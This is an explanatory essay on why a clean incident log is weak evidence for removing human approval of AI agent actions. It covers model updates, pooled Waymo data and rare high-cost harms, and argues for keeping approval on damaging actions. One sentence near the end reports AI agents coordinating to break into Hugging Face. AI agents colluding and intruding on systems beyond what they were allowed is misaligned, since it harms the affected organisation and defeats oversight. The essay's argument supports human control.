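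Software changes limit how much can be learned from any log. If a developer replaces the model after every million actions and there are no incidents in three million actions, the upper limit on each version's incident rate is three per million. It would be one per million if a single version had performed all three million actions.

Waymo combines data from all its software releases to get more precise results. This is reasonable if the releases are about equally safe, but it can hide a less safe one. A release that drove 5 million miles with three times the usual injury rate would add only about seven crashes to the 183.

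If teams with and without approval get each update on the same day, the comparison between them stays fair, although each version may have too few incidents to support a conclusion. An update can also change how much the approver helps. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a person to recognise.

Rare, severe harms are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent acting without human approval does $10,000 of damage once in 10,000 actions and $100 million of damage once in 10 million. The common harm costs an average of $1 per action, and the rare one costs $10. A trial of a million actions would produce about 100 of the common harms and have a 90% chance of producing none of the rare ones. If it produced none, an estimate based on the trial's losses would leave out about nine-tenths of the expected loss.

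Running more agents at once may not help much, because agents that share a model can fail together, and OpenAI's agents coordinated when they broke into Hugging Face.

A clean log is not enough reason to drop approval for actions that could do damage on that scale, such as wiping a company's main database. The company can keep requiring approval for those actions and test removing it for routine edits. California made a similar distinction in November, when it barred driverless Waymos from freeways but let them keep running on city streets.
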